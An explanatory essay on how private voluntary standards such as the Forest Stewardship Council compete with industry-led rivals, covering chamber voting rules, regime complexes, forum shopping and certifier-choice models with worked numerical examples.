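# How private voluntary standards compete, and what industry-led standards do to multistakeholder ones

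## What are private voluntary standards, and who writes them?

A private voluntary standard is a written set of requirements drawn up by companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) or both together, which no law obliges a firm to meet. Such standards cover how foresters log, how garment factories treat their workers, how chemical plants prevent accidents and how web browsers read a page. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body to write such standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its reported working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

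The main distinction is between industry-led and multistakeholder standards. The firms that an industry-led standard applies to, or their association, control its content and governance. In a multistakeholder standard, civil society holds formal decision rights alongside business, and sometimes government does too. Civil society here means NGOs, unions, consumer groups and academics who represent neither firms nor governments. A standard's voting rules determine which kind it is, regardless of who attends its meetings. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental and social groups founded with part of the timber trade in 1993, publishes its voting rules in detail.

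### From draft to label

The FSC system's top-level document is its Principles and Criteria, which set out what responsible forest management requires worldwide. FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the French version of its constitution, assign the review of this document to the General Assembly, a meeting of all members held at least once every three years. National standards adapt the Principles and Criteria to the forests of individual countries.

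A member who wants a new rule submits a motion. The deadline for the October 2025 assembly was 31 January, which left about nine months for bargaining. Under its rules of procedure, FSC (2025) allowed changes to a motion during the assembly week only if ten members from each of its three voting groups had signed the new text. Members contribute their dues and time to this stage. FSC pays its staff, and the secretariat can help members who cannot afford to attend, with priority for those from the global South.

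FSC leaves forest inspections to certification bodies, private companies that forest owners hire to audit them against the standard. An accreditation body, ASI, checks the certification bodies. *Forest Management & Stump-to-Forest Gate Chain-of-Custody Evaluation Report Supplement* (2025), by the certifier SCS, lists a full evaluation in 2023, annual evaluations in 2024 and 2025, and blank columns for two more. Auditors grade their findings. For one Australian forest manager, *FSC SCS Assessment Detail* records two observations at the 2023 recertification and, a year later, four minor breaches and one major breach, which the manager appealed.

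An owner who passes receives a certificate, which is a third party's statement that a firm or product meets a standard. SGS, an inspection company, issued one to the state forests around Szczecin in Poland. It lists the Polish national standard of October 2024 and a second document on the use of FSC's trademarks, which matters commercially because it governs the label. Sawmills, printers and traders further along the supply chain need their own "chain of custody" certificates for products in shops to carry the label. These far outnumber the forest certificates. SCS manages about 4,000 of them and some 200 for forests.

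Money flows in the opposite direction, from certified firms to their certifier, which pays FSC an annual administration fee. FSC's *AAF Policy* bases the fee for processors and traders on their turnover in forest products. The fee supplies most of FSC's income, according to its *Annual Administration Fee Update for Chain of Custody Certification*. When FSC (2025) announced a rise of 5.7 per cent from January 2026, it asked certifiers to inform their clients and adjust their prices. So the firms bound by the standard finance most of the system, including the drafting, and they recover the cost only if buyers will pay for the label.

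The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the auditor's customer is the company being audited. *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting*, an article by Earthsight, a campaign group that has attacked FSC for years, describes a "race to the bottom" among certifiers. Earthsight is not neutral, but it also cites a report that FSC itself commissioned and that, according to Earthsight, acknowledged the threat. FSC replied that reform might raise costs and deter companies, and the matter remained unresolved.

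### Why firms comply without a legal duty

The most direct pressure to get certified comes from customers. *Fairness and equality for all in forest management certification* (2022), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, calls FSC the preferred scheme of manufacturers of furniture, flooring, paper, packaging and textiles. This is one commentator's impression, not a survey finding. Once a manufacturer requires the certificate in its purchase contracts, a sawmill without one loses the order, even though the state does not require certification.

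Reputation works less predictably. A retailer can point to a label when asked where its wood comes from, but campaigners can also test the label's claim. Two Earthsight reports link Ikea, a founding member of FSC, to certified wood from Ukraine and Russia that Earthsight says was illegal. Insurers and lenders can in principle add another kind of pressure. They cannot watch a firm's daily conduct, so they may treat a certificate as a rough sign of lower risk and set their terms accordingly.

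Firms may hope that a working standard will persuade legislators not to regulate their industry, or that a certificate will count as proof of compliance if they do. FSC's members want this second kind of recognition, and at their last assembly they passed a motion to improve the recognition of FSC certification in international regulation (FSC, 2025). But legislators may not grant it. The European Union's draft deforestation law, as Earthsight described it in 2022, gave no certification scheme a formal role.

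None of these motives requires a firm to help write the rules. FSC UK's *Global Governance & Staff* explains that membership is separate from certification, so a company can carry the FSC label without having a vote on the rules behind it.

### The governance triangle

The usual map of who runs such schemes is a triangle with states, firms and NGOs at its corners, from Abbott and Snidal's chapter *The Governance Triangle* (2009). *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, also by Abbott and Snidal, places each scheme according to the roles these actors play in its operation. A scheme that one group runs alone lies near a corner, one that two groups share lies along a side, and one that needs all three lies towards the middle.

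By that rule, Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, belongs at the firm corner because the industry's own associations run it. FSC belongs on the side between firms and NGOs. Its statutes keep it independent of governments, and state-owned bodies may join under conditions but cannot sit on the board. The Polish state, which owns the Szczecin forests, is a customer of FSC because it holds a certificate, but this gives it no part in governing the scheme. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a code on how oil and mining companies use guards and soldiers, belong in the middle because governments, companies and NGOs govern them jointly.

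The map shows who takes part but not how much say each participant has. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) lies on the same side of the triangle as FSC, with companies and NGOs as members. RSPO's *Protecting multistakeholder representation at the General Assembly* records that members voted 239 to 101 against a resolution requiring every category of member to be present for an assembly to be valid. FSC, by contrast, has for years required a quorum at its assembly of more than half the voting power in each group.

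### Who can outvote whom

An industry-controlled board might have twelve seats, eight for companies and four for NGOs, and decide by simple majority. A proposal would then need seven votes, so the company directors could pass it over the objections of all four NGO directors, even if one company director also voted against it.

FSC's board also has twelve seats, four for each of three chambers: economic, social and environmental. The four economic directors would need at least three other votes for a majority. In the assembly above the board, each chamber holds 33.3 per cent of the vote however many members it has, split equally between members from the North and the South, according to FSC's *Governance*. A company that joins therefore dilutes the votes of other companies but not the NGOs' share. FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* sets a stricter rule for the assembly than the board's, requiring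 a motion to win both a simple majority in every chamber and two thirds of all votes.

A motion needs two thirds of the total vote and more than half of the vote in each chamber. If the whole economic chamber votes yes, that yields 33.3 per cent of the total, half of what the motion needs. The rest has to come from the other two chambers. If the economic and social chambers back a motion unanimously and the environmental chamber opposes it, the total reaches two thirds, but the motion still fails because it lacks a majority in the environmental chamber. A motion with 55 per cent support in each chamber also fails, because its total is only 55 per cent.

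Earthsight's figures for votes at the 2022 assembly show how the rule works in practice. A motion that would have let FSC expel members for denigrating it won 73 per cent of the economic chamber but failed because the social and environmental chambers rejected it. (Earthsight had organised the open letter whose signatories were at risk of expulsion.) The rule also lets the economic chamber block motions. A motion for mandatory tracing of timber won 74 per cent of the total vote but failed because the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it. Another motion, which would have required any firm that advertises a chain of custody certificate to handle at least some certified wood, won 69 per cent overall but failed because 74 per cent of the economic chamber opposed it. Earthsight counts a third motion, on the culture at FSC's headquarters, as a further industry veto, but it won only 52 per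 cent overall and would have missed the required two thirds anyway.

Half of one chamber, or a sixth of all votes, can therefore block a motion. In Mongabay's *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose* (2017), a veteran of eight assemblies complained that the economic chamber had begun to vote as a bloc against motions that mattered to the other two chambers, without explanation or prior negotiation. Companies can't write the standard alone under this system, but they can block changes to it.

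### A vote, a seat and an advisory role

Organisations often say that civil society "has a place" in a standard, which can mean very different powers. FSC's rules distinguish four roles. A vote in the assembly is the strongest, because the board may not alter a motion that the members have passed and must report to them on carrying it out. A seat on the board brings information, influence over the agenda and one voice among twelve, though its value depends on who holds the other eleven seats. Technical advisers attend board meetings at the board's invitation and have no vote. Under the rules, observers at the assembly have "neither voice nor vote".

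One group can hold some of these rights and lack others. Certification companies vote in FSC's economic chamber, but the FSC statutes bar both them and trade associations from the board. Indigenous organisations have no chamber of their own, though they may join whichever chamber fits their aims, and FSC has a Permanent Indigenous Peoples Committee. A motion to create an Indigenous chamber appears in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) but not in FSC's list of motions that passed.

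Voting members can also halt decisions by withholding their votes, which advisers cannot do. Preferred by Nature's *FSC General Assembly 2014 key outcomes* (2014) recounts that members of the social chamber, angry at the defeat of a motion, walked out and left the assembly without a quorum. Voting stopped until they returned. Preferred by Nature also reports a complaint that the social chamber lacked the resources for the negotiations that precede each assembly. Equal votes do not help much with this, because a trade association can pay staff to work on forty motions for nine months and a small union usually cannot.

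### Two grounds for accepting a private rule

Because no parliament backs a private standard, its authority depends on whether people accept it. Political scientists say a standard-setting body has input legitimacy when people accept its authority because those affected take part in its decisions, and output legitimacy when they accept it because its rules solve the problem.

FSC's chambers mainly support its claim that different interests have a say in the rules. Earthsight mostly attacks the results, arguing that illegal timber still passes under the label and that balanced voting has failed to prevent this. A committee of engineers from competing firms may write a rule that works without giving outsiders a say. Such a rule may be enough for a technical format. It is harder to defend when it sets how much risk people outside the industry must bear, especially if they cannot check whether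 it works.

### Displace, complement or undermine

An industry-led standard that appears beside a multistakeholder one, as industry forest schemes did beside FSC, can affect it in three ways.

An industry-led standard may displace a multistakeholder one, drawing away users and participants until the multistakeholder standard no longer guides conduct. Firms would then let their certificates lapse, large buyers would rewrite their contracts to name the other label, and members would resign or stop voting. The test is whether the older standard loses users it would otherwise have kept. Growth of the newer standard proves little by itself, because its users may be firms that never held any certificate.

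An industry-led standard complements a multistakeholder one when it adds coverage, technical content or resources while the multistakeholder standard keeps its users and decision rights. Firms might hold both certificates, or the industry standard might cover sites and problems that the multistakeholder one leaves out. The multistakeholder body might also adopt the industry's technical methods, as long as it votes to do so. If it had to accept them without review to keep its members, it would have lost its decision rights in practice, even if its statutes still granted them.

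A rival standard undermines a multistakeholder one when it weakens that standard's requirements, funding or credibility without replacing it. This is the hardest of the three to detect, since the number of certificates may hold steady or even rise. The signs are successive drafts that drop requirements the rival lacks, falling income in the accounts, and the departure of groups whose presence made the label believable. FSC's accounts would be worth checking because its main fee is based on turnover, so losing a few very large firms could cut its budget while barely changing the number of certificates. Weak rules alone do not prove undermining. FSC's economic chamber voted down mandatory tracing in 2022, but companies have their own reasons to avoid that cost. Proof would require evidence that a cheaper label changed their votes or the other chambers' willingness to press them.

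## Why do several standards arise for one problem?

Nobody has the authority to decide who writes the standard for a given problem. FSC needed no permission to start work in 1993, and neither did the forest industry when it set up its own schemes. Political scientists call a field like this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no agreed hierarchy. They developed the idea for treaties, but it also fits private standards with some adjustment.

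### Overlapping treaties with no hierarchy

Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, developed the concept of a regime complex by studying the rules for seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them. For centuries anyone could take a seed sample and breed from it. In the twentieth century new technology made this material far more valuable, and companies and governments began to claim property rights in it. The rules that followed came from five sources, none of which outranks the others. A 1961 convention protects the breeders of new plant varieties. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosts agreements on crops, and a network of research centres runs international gene banks. The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets minimum rules on intellectual property, while the UN Convention on Biological Diversity covers conservation and the sharing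 of profits from genetic material.

Without a hierarchy, each new rule has to fit around those already in force. When WTO negotiators took up plant varieties in the late 1980s, breeders already had special rights under one agreement, and an FAO text declared all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The negotiators could not agree on one approach, so they let countries choose between patents and some other "effective" form of protection. Governments also took their demands to whichever body suited them (forum shopping). The WTO and the biodiversity convention have broadly the same member states, but trade ministries negotiated in one and environment ministries in the other. The two sets of rules partly contradict each other.

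Contradictions like this build up where two agreements overlap, and people often have to find a practical answer before anyone rewrites the texts. The gene banks had always given samples to anyone who asked. Then the biodiversity convention recognised each country's rights over its own plants. The gene banks tried separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones, but a modern crop variety descends from dozens of strains, so dividing the credit by origin was nearly impossible. After a decade, a new treaty settled the matter by creating an open pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Companies that sell products bred from the pool pay part of their profits into a fund. Some contradictions are deliberate. Raustiala and Victor call it "strategic inconsistency" when states write rules that clash with an existing agreement in order to force a renegotiation.

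States could in principle avoid this by negotiating one comprehensive treaty. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, expect such a treaty only where nearly all the most powerful players want much the same thing. Climate policy does not meet that condition. It covers several problems, from cutting emissions to paying for adaptation, which call for different institutions. Countries with similar interests form clubs for their own benefit and see little gain in admitting others. Early movers also resist change. The European Union, for example, had built its domestic policy around binding targets and emissions trading, and found other approaches hard to adopt.

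Keohane and Victor think a regime complex can be better than a single institution in some respects, because a single institution is a monopoly whose faults are hard to correct. Their example is the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for crediting emission cuts in developing countries. Studies they cite suggest that perhaps two thirds or more of its credits represented no real reduction, yet the UN process could not fix the problem. They would judge a regime complex on its coherence, accountability, effectiveness, clarity and durability, and on how well its rules track scientific knowledge. They concede that a badly fragmented one may end in gridlock or a race to the bottom.

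Private standards also lack a hierarchy, since no court will rule that an FSC certificate outranks a rival's. But a firm facing two conflicting private standards can drop one, whereas a government that has joined two conflicting treaties has obligations under both and must in time reconcile them. The pressure that eventually produced the crop treaty is therefore weaker among private bodies, and their standards can contradict each other for as long as each body keeps enough users.

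### Low founding costs and empty niches

Private bodies are also much easier to start. Abbott, Green and Keohane, in *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, explain their spread with a theory that researchers first applied to populations of businesses, unions and newspapers. Each type of organisation depends on a niche, meaning the resources and conditions it needs to survive. A standards body needs money, staff, some public credibility and firms that will adopt its rules. While a type of organisation is new, each addition makes the type more familiar and acceptable, so numbers grow faster. Later the niche fills up, newcomers struggle to find members and funds, and growth slows or reverses. Abbott and colleagues place private standards bodies in the stage of rapid growth and intergovernmental organisations in the stage where growth has stalled.

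Some institutions take far more time and effort to set up than others. The Kyoto Protocol's member states voted in 2001 to create a fund for adaptation to climate change and agreed on how to govern it in 2007. The fund approved its first project in 2010. That same year, a group of environmental organisations and investors founded the Climate Bonds Initiative, which had a prototype standard for private "climate bonds" a year later.

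A private body can also enter a market without competing with existing standards for users. When the Green-e Climate programme started, several standards already certified carbon offsets, which are credits for emission cuts made elsewhere. Green-e Climate chose to regulate the retailers who sell offsets to the public, and it requires each offset to come from a project certified by an established standard.

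This theory is better at explaining why private standards are numerous than why several cover the same ground. It assumes that founders look for empty niches, but the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which has its base in business, competes with FSC for the same adopters, funding and public approval. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge this and treat forestry as an exception. Their evidence comes from climate governance, which they chose because the theory was likely to hold there, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Forestry points to a motive that the theory leaves out, which is control over the standard. Companies that wanted that control had to get it outside FSC, even though FSC already covered forests.

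### Why rival schemes do not merge

Some duplicate standards survive, and low founding costs don't explain why. Others disappear. The Gold Standard, an offset scheme, took over CarbonFix, which certified forest carbon projects. Duplicate labour standards have been more persistent. Fransen (2011), in *Why do private governance organizations not converge*, describes schemes that compete for companies' participation, which makes them all work less well. In the clothing industry, the schemes kept competing despite attempts to bring them together.

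That fits poorly with one theory of convergence, which holds that people who write standards will learn from one another and come to share norms if they meet often enough. *Order out of Chaos* (Green 2013) mentions this possibility but sets it aside because shared norms are hard to separate from material incentives. Fransen uses politics and institutions to explain why labour schemes stay separate, and voting rules show how these could obstruct a merger. Suppose a scheme with three equal chambers, like FSC's, wanted to merge with one whose board has eight company directors out of twelve. The new body would need a single set of rules. The companies would lose their majority if it adopted equal chambers, and the NGOs and unions would lose their power to block a decision if it adopted the industry board's rules. Either side could therefore reject the merger even if the two schemes agreed on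 every requirement about overtime and fire exits.

Setting up a body to coordinate rival standards may not help either. Fransen (2015) examined such bodies among private sustainability standards and concluded that they may reproduce the coordination problems they exist to solve.

### Carbon accounting and the pull of a common method

Carbon accounting took a different course. In 2001 the World Resources Institute, an environmental organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business group, published the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for companies to add up their emissions. The UN Environment Programme was working on a similar tool that never caught on. According to Abbott and colleagues, 81 per cent of Global 500 companies reported their emissions in 2012 using standards derived from the Protocol. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO)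 based its own standard, ISO 14064-1, on the Protocol, and the two are very similar in substance.

Green measured how far the wider field had converged on such documents. She found 30 private carbon standards in use across borders in 2011, almost three quarters of them created between 2005 and 2009. She recorded which standards recognised which others, either by accepting their certificates or by borrowing their rules. Adding the outside standards that these 30 recognised gave a network of 41. Only 14.2 per cent of the possible links among offset standards existed, but recognition was concentrated on a few standards. Of the 40 other standards in the network, 15 recognised the CDM, 12 recognised ISO 14064-1 and 11 recognised the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Among offset standards, 79 per cent recognised the CDM.

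Green gives two reasons for this pattern. Companies that buy offsets hope that a future law will accept them, so private bodies keep their rules compatible with the main public scheme. Private bodies also gain credibility by association with respected standards, which matters to buyers who fear the embarrassment of buying a worthless credit. Her interviews with standard-setters lend some support to both reasons, but her measure of recognition is generous, because it counts even a mention of another standard-setter in a methodological document. The first reason also doesn't easily explain why only one standard in the network recognised the EU's emissions trading scheme. Green argues that the scheme's future was secure, so nobody needed to hedge. The scheme may also have had little to offer people who wanted a way to measure offsets, because it was a trading market.

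Some thirty carbon standards were on offer, but many of them drew on the same few documents for their measurements. They probably shared methods because a company's emissions figures are more useful to investors when its competitors calculate theirs the same way. There were probably many labels because companies use them to stand out, which leaves room for somebody to offer another.

ISO holds a similar position for many products and production processes. Its standards are voluntary, but Abbott and colleagues point out that producers who ignore them often can't enter certain markets, and that ISO faces little competition. Firms still disagree about what the rule should be, but they have to argue their case in the committee that drafts it, because a rival standard would not get their products into those markets. A seat on the committee also matters more to NGOs, because they cannot take their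 support to a competing label.

### How standards bodies deal with one another

Abbott and colleagues sort the strategies of standards bodies into competition, cooperation and adaptation, and treat domination as the toughest form of competition. Green adds another relationship, recognition, which can be one-way.

| Relationship | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Nearly everyone in the field adopts one body's rules | ISO's product and process standards |
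| Competition | Bodies seek the same adopters, money and approval | FSC and PEFC |
| Cooperation | Bodies adjust to each other or pool their work | The Global Reporting Initiative and the Carbon Disclosure Project began aligning their disclosure standards in 2010 |
| Adaptation | One body changes its own practices or moves to a less crowded niche | The Natural Forest Standard covers only fairly large conservation and restoration projects without commercial forestry |
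| Recognition | One body accepts another's certificates or borrows its rules | The Carbon Neutral standard accepts Gold Standard offsets |

A body's choice among these depends on its power. Strong bodies can compete, while weaker ones have to cooperate on poor terms or find another niche. Two relationships can also exist at the same time. The British government uses private forest standards in its purchasing policy. When it found that PEFC did not meet its transparency requirements, PEFC adapted its governance so that it could keep competing with FSC.

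A multistakeholder standard can gain or lose from any of these relationships. If an industry scheme recognises FSC certificates, more firms may find the certificates useful. But if buyers start treating the two labels as equivalent, they may stop asking for FSC.

### What makes a field fragment or concentrate

The most direct evidence comes from *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards* (Fransen and Conzelmann, 2015), which compares four fields. Private regulation was cohesive for safety and the environment in chemicals and for labour conditions in electronics, but fragmented in forestry and for labour conditions in clothing. Fransen and Conzelmann attribute the difference to how an industry's characteristics interact with the design of its first standards body.

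Forestry and chemicals show how the design could matter. FSC gives companies a third of the votes, so those that wanted more had a motive to found a rival. Chemical companies already control Responsible Care through their associations. Critics outside the industry might want a stricter scheme, but they own no chemical plants that they could enrol in it. Four cases are too few to say how much of the contrast comes from the design and how much from the industries.

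A single standard can also emerge without industry control. An environmental organisation and a business group backed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol from the start, so neither side had an obvious reason to write another. Being first does not guarantee that a standard will remain the only one. FSC had no competitors when it started but later acquired one, and in Green's network the correlation between a standard's age and the recognition it received was only 0.173.

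Keohane and Victor's condition for a single treaty seems to carry over best to private standards. A field settles on one standard when the players who could sustain a rival are content with the body they have. In private standards those players are mostly large firms, because they bring money and adopters. They may also stay with a body they dislike if leaving would make their figures impossible to compare or shut their products out of a market. Where neither risk applies, dissatisfied firms can easily found a second standard, and its survival depends on whether buyers will accept it.

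## How do companies choose among competing standards?

A company that wants a certificate has to satisfy the body that issues it, and buyers have to believe the certificate. A lenient body is easier to satisfy, but its approval may not persuade buyers. When several bodies could set or certify a rule, choosing the one expected to give the most favourable result is called forum shopping. Lawyers first used the term for litigants who pick their court, and trade disputes between governments are a clear example of the practice.

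### Trade disputes and the value of a precedent

In the 1990s, Mexico, the United States and Canada belonged to both the WTO and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had separate procedures for settling disputes. Mexico used NAFTA to challenge American limits on broom imports. The legal analysis *Choice of Jurisdiction in International Trade Disputes* says that case could have gone to either forum. The United States took its complaint about Canada's treatment of foreign magazines to the WTO.

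*Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch, 2007) argues that a government deciding where to file a trade dispute considers the precedent a ruling would set, as well as where it expects the better ruling. A WTO ruling affects a country's trade with every WTO member, while a NAFTA ruling affects only its trade with two neighbours. A government that wants to use the same argument against many other countries prefers the WTO. If its own policies are open to the same complaint, it may prefer a narrow precedent or none at all, because other governments could use a broad one against it.

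*Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis 2009) describes lobby groups and governments on both sides of a trade dispute trying to get the rules that favour them. When the United States challenged a Mexican tax on soft drinks at the WTO, Mexico wanted the wider dispute over sugar decided under NAFTA. The WTO heard the case anyway and ruled against the tax.

A company can hold two certificates at once, or try a second certifier after the first has turned it down. A government choosing a trade tribunal may have to stick with its first choice. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, a government that has requested a panel in one forum can't use the others for the same dispute. A certificate is also of little use if buyers ignore it, whereas a trade ruling has legal force even if the loser finds it unconvincing.

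### The friendliest certifier that users still believe

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) starts from this need to persuade. It calls the party seeking approval the sponsor, which might own a patented technology it wants included in a standard, or might simply be promoting an idea. The users are the people who may adopt or buy what the sponsor offers.

Lerner and Tirole's model has three stages. First, the sponsor picks a certifier from a range of bodies, some more concerned with sponsors' interests and others with users'. The certifier then studies the offering, may ask for changes, and either endorses it or refuses. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. The sponsor faces a trade-off because a tougher certifier is less likely to approve the offering, but users are more likely to adopt what it does approve, or to pay more for it.

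Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out a short version of the mathematics. A user's benefit from adopting is

U = a + b + c

where a is the strength of the technology as everyone sees it, b is a hidden part of its quality, and c is the size of the sponsor's concessions to users, such as free patent licences. Users adopt if they expect U to be at least zero. The sponsor's profit, π(c), falls as its concessions grow. Neither the sponsor nor the users know b. The certifier discovers it and approves if

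a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0

The number α measures how much the certifier favours sponsors. If α is zero, the certifier approves only technologies that benefit users. As α rises, it also approves some that leave users worse off, because it gives more weight to the sponsor's profit.

Users know how much the certifier favours the sponsor (α), so they can work out the lowest quality (b) it would accept, and from that the average quality of everything it approves. They adopt only if this average is high enough. The sponsor therefore chooses α and its concessions (c) together, to maximise its profit multiplied by its chance of approval. A sponsor with a strong technology can choose a certifier that favours it more and concede less, because users already think well of what it offers.

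When the concession is a lower royalty, the sponsor never gains from a certifier that gives the sponsor's profit more weight than the users' benefit. The sponsor can collect part of the users' benefit through the royalty, so it has its own reason to want a product that users value.

Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation reduces social welfare when a standard is attractive. Both conclusions fit technology licensing better than forestry or chemicals, because the model includes sponsors, certifiers and users but not third parties, such as people who live downstream of a chemical plant. Buyers may be content with a standard that leaves those people exposed.

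### A worked example

The numbers in this simplified example are not from Lerner and Tirole. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A certifier approves every product above a threshold t, and users adopt an approved product if the average quality of approved products is at least 0.7. That average is halfway between t and 1, so t must be at least 0.4 for users to adopt. The sponsor picks a certifier with a threshold of exactly 0.4, and its product passes 60 per cent of the time.

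A softer certifier with a threshold of 0.3 would approve the product 70 per cent of the time, but average quality would be 0.65, too low for users to adopt the product. A stricter threshold of 0.6 would raise average quality to 0.8, but the sponsor would gain nothing from exceeding what users require, and its chance of approval would drop to 40 per cent.

A weaker sponsor might have a quality between 0 and 0.8. The average quality of its approved products is then halfway between the threshold t and 0.8, so it needs a threshold of 0.6 to reach the 0.7 average that the same users require. Only a quarter of its possible quality range lies above 0.6. If it offers a concession, such as a free licence, and users then accept an average of 0.6, a threshold of 0.4 is enough again and the chance of approval doubles.

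| Sponsor | Average quality users require | Threshold needed | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (quality 0 to 1) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Weaker (quality 0 to 0.8), no concession | 0.7 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Weaker (quality 0 to 0.8), with concession | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% |

Whether the concession is worthwhile depends on how much profit the weaker sponsor gives up. If the sponsor would earn 100 from adoption without the concession and has a 25% chance of adoption, its expected profit is 25. A concession that doubles that chance to 50% but cuts earnings to 70 raises expected profit to 35, while one that cuts earnings to 40 lowers it to 20. In this example, the sponsor gains from any concession that takes less than half its profit.

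So weaker sponsors need stricter certifiers or larger concessions. In forestry, this would mean that an FSC certificate is more useful to a logging company with a poor reputation than to one that buyers already trust, which might manage with an industry label. Many people would instead expect the worst companies to seek out the weakest label.

The two expectations differ mainly in what they assume a company knows about itself. In Lerner and Tirole's model, the sponsor knows no more about its hidden quality than users do. That is plausible for an untested technology, but a logging company usually knows how it logs, and if it knows it would fail a strict audit, it has no reason to pay for one. In Gill and Sgroi's *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, the sponsor knows its own quality and can set its price after seeing the test result. That sponsor always chooses either the toughest or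 the softest test available, because it can raise its price after passing a tough test or cut it after failing a soft one.

In the basic model, the sponsor also applies only once. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole find conditions under which a seller first tries a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then turns to a less demanding one if it fails. In the example, suppose the stronger sponsor is secretly rejected at a threshold of 0.6 and then passes at 0.4. Its quality must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the average of 0.5 is too low for users to accept if they knew about the rejection. If users suspect that this is common, they have reason to distrust the softer certificate even when a sponsor applied there first.

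### Evidence from technology standards bodies

In a 2007 paper in the RAND Journal of Economics, Chiao and colleagues tested the model on 59 standards bodies, most of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. The sample ranges from ISO and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, to small groups of companies promoting a single technology. The researchers started from an existing list, followed references to other bodies, and recorded the rules in force in October 2002.

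Each body received a score from zero to four for its friendliness to sponsors. It earned one point for being a special interest group, which is often small and open only by invitation, and one point each if all its members were corporations, if it decided by simple majority, and if it was founded after 1995. A separate score measured the concessions each body demanded. That score rose if patent holders had to license their patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and rose again if the licences had to be free. It also rose if the body had binding procedures for settling disputes.

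As the model predicts, friendlier bodies demanded less. The correlation between the scores for friendliness and demands was −0.53, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for the type of technology. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on the friendliness score, against 1.6 for the rest. None of the bodies with only corporate members required free licences, while 24 per cent of the others did.

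A simpler explanation for this pattern, though, is that a body with users or academics among its members will probably write rules that suit them, whether or not sponsors shop around. The study compares the rules of different bodies but does not follow any sponsor as it chooses between them. It also leaves out bodies that had already closed, some of which may have failed because their rules attracted no sponsors or persuaded no users.

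Chiao and colleagues also examined whether user-friendly bodies can make heavy demands because they face little competition. The typical body had 13 or 14 others in its technical field, and controlling for this number made no real difference to the result. Their theory makes a different prediction for fields with few bodies. A sponsor-friendly body there may have to demand large concessions because users would otherwise distrust its approval, while a user-friendly one may demand little to attract owners of strong technologies.

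To check this, they split the sample by the number of rivals. Three of the four components of friendliness had a statistically significant link with concessions when there were many rivals, but none did when there were few. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because each half contained fewer than 30 bodies and the overall friendliness score was significant in both, with coefficients of similar size.

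The evidence that stronger technologies go to friendlier bodies is weak. The researchers could not measure the appeal of each standard, so they used the maturity of its technical field as a proxy. Bodies in mature fields averaged 1.7 on the friendliness score and the others 1.1, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the 2006 version of the paper, the coefficient in a regression meant to confirm this has the opposite sign from the one described in the text.

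Concessions also have to bind the sponsor, which the model assumes they do. In 1992 an association of computer makers approved a design for connecting components inside personal computers. Members' representatives, including Dell's, had certified that they knew of no intellectual property that the design would violate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Dell began to assert a patent on the design after manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers that used it. In a 1995 settlement, Dell agreed not to enforce the patent. Rambus, which held patents on memory chips, did better in a similar dispute. Its internal emails said that it intended not to disclose a relevant patent filing to the standards body, but an appeals court ruled that its duty to disclose had been very narrow.

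A rule that members must disclose their patents in advance gives users some protection against such surprises, but it also lets sponsors' competitors learn which patents matter. Only 5 per cent of the bodies with a disclosure rule also required free licences, compared with 38 per cent of those without one. This is likely because users have less to fear from discovering a patent late if the licence is free.

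### When buyers cannot tell the labels apart

Lerner and Tirole assume that users know how strict each certifier is, which is a demanding assumption for people buying coffee. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Choosing the Right Eco-Label for Your Product* cites a directory in which the number of eco-labels had grown from about a dozen in the 1990s to more than 435. Consumers admitted they had trouble distinguishing the six or more labels for coffee alone.

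*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) studies buyers who are unsure how demanding a label is. These buyers judge the label partly by the products that carry it. If a product with a bad reputation has the label, the product may be better than they thought, or the label may be easy to get. The paper calls this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member.

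The earlier example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the effect. Suppose buyers think it equally likely that a label has a threshold of 0.6 or that it approves everything. A product from the stronger sponsor would pass the strict test 40 per cent of the time, and one from the weaker sponsor 25 per cent. When buyers see the label on a product, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the label is strict at about 29 per cent if the product comes from the stronger sponsor and 20 per cent if it comes from the weaker one. The expected quality of the labelled product is then 0.59 for the stronger sponsor and 0.46 for the weaker one, both below the required 0.7.

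This reverses part of the advice from Lerner and Tirole's model. The weaker sponsor most needs a strict certifier, but it gains least from one if buyers do not know the certifier is strict. It would do better with a label already well known for being strict, or with a concession buyers can see for themselves.

According to *Label Confusion*, each label becomes less informative as the number of labels grows, because buyers become less sure what any of them means. An industry label could therefore reduce the value of a multistakeholder one if buyers confused the two, even if no buyer considered the industry label better.

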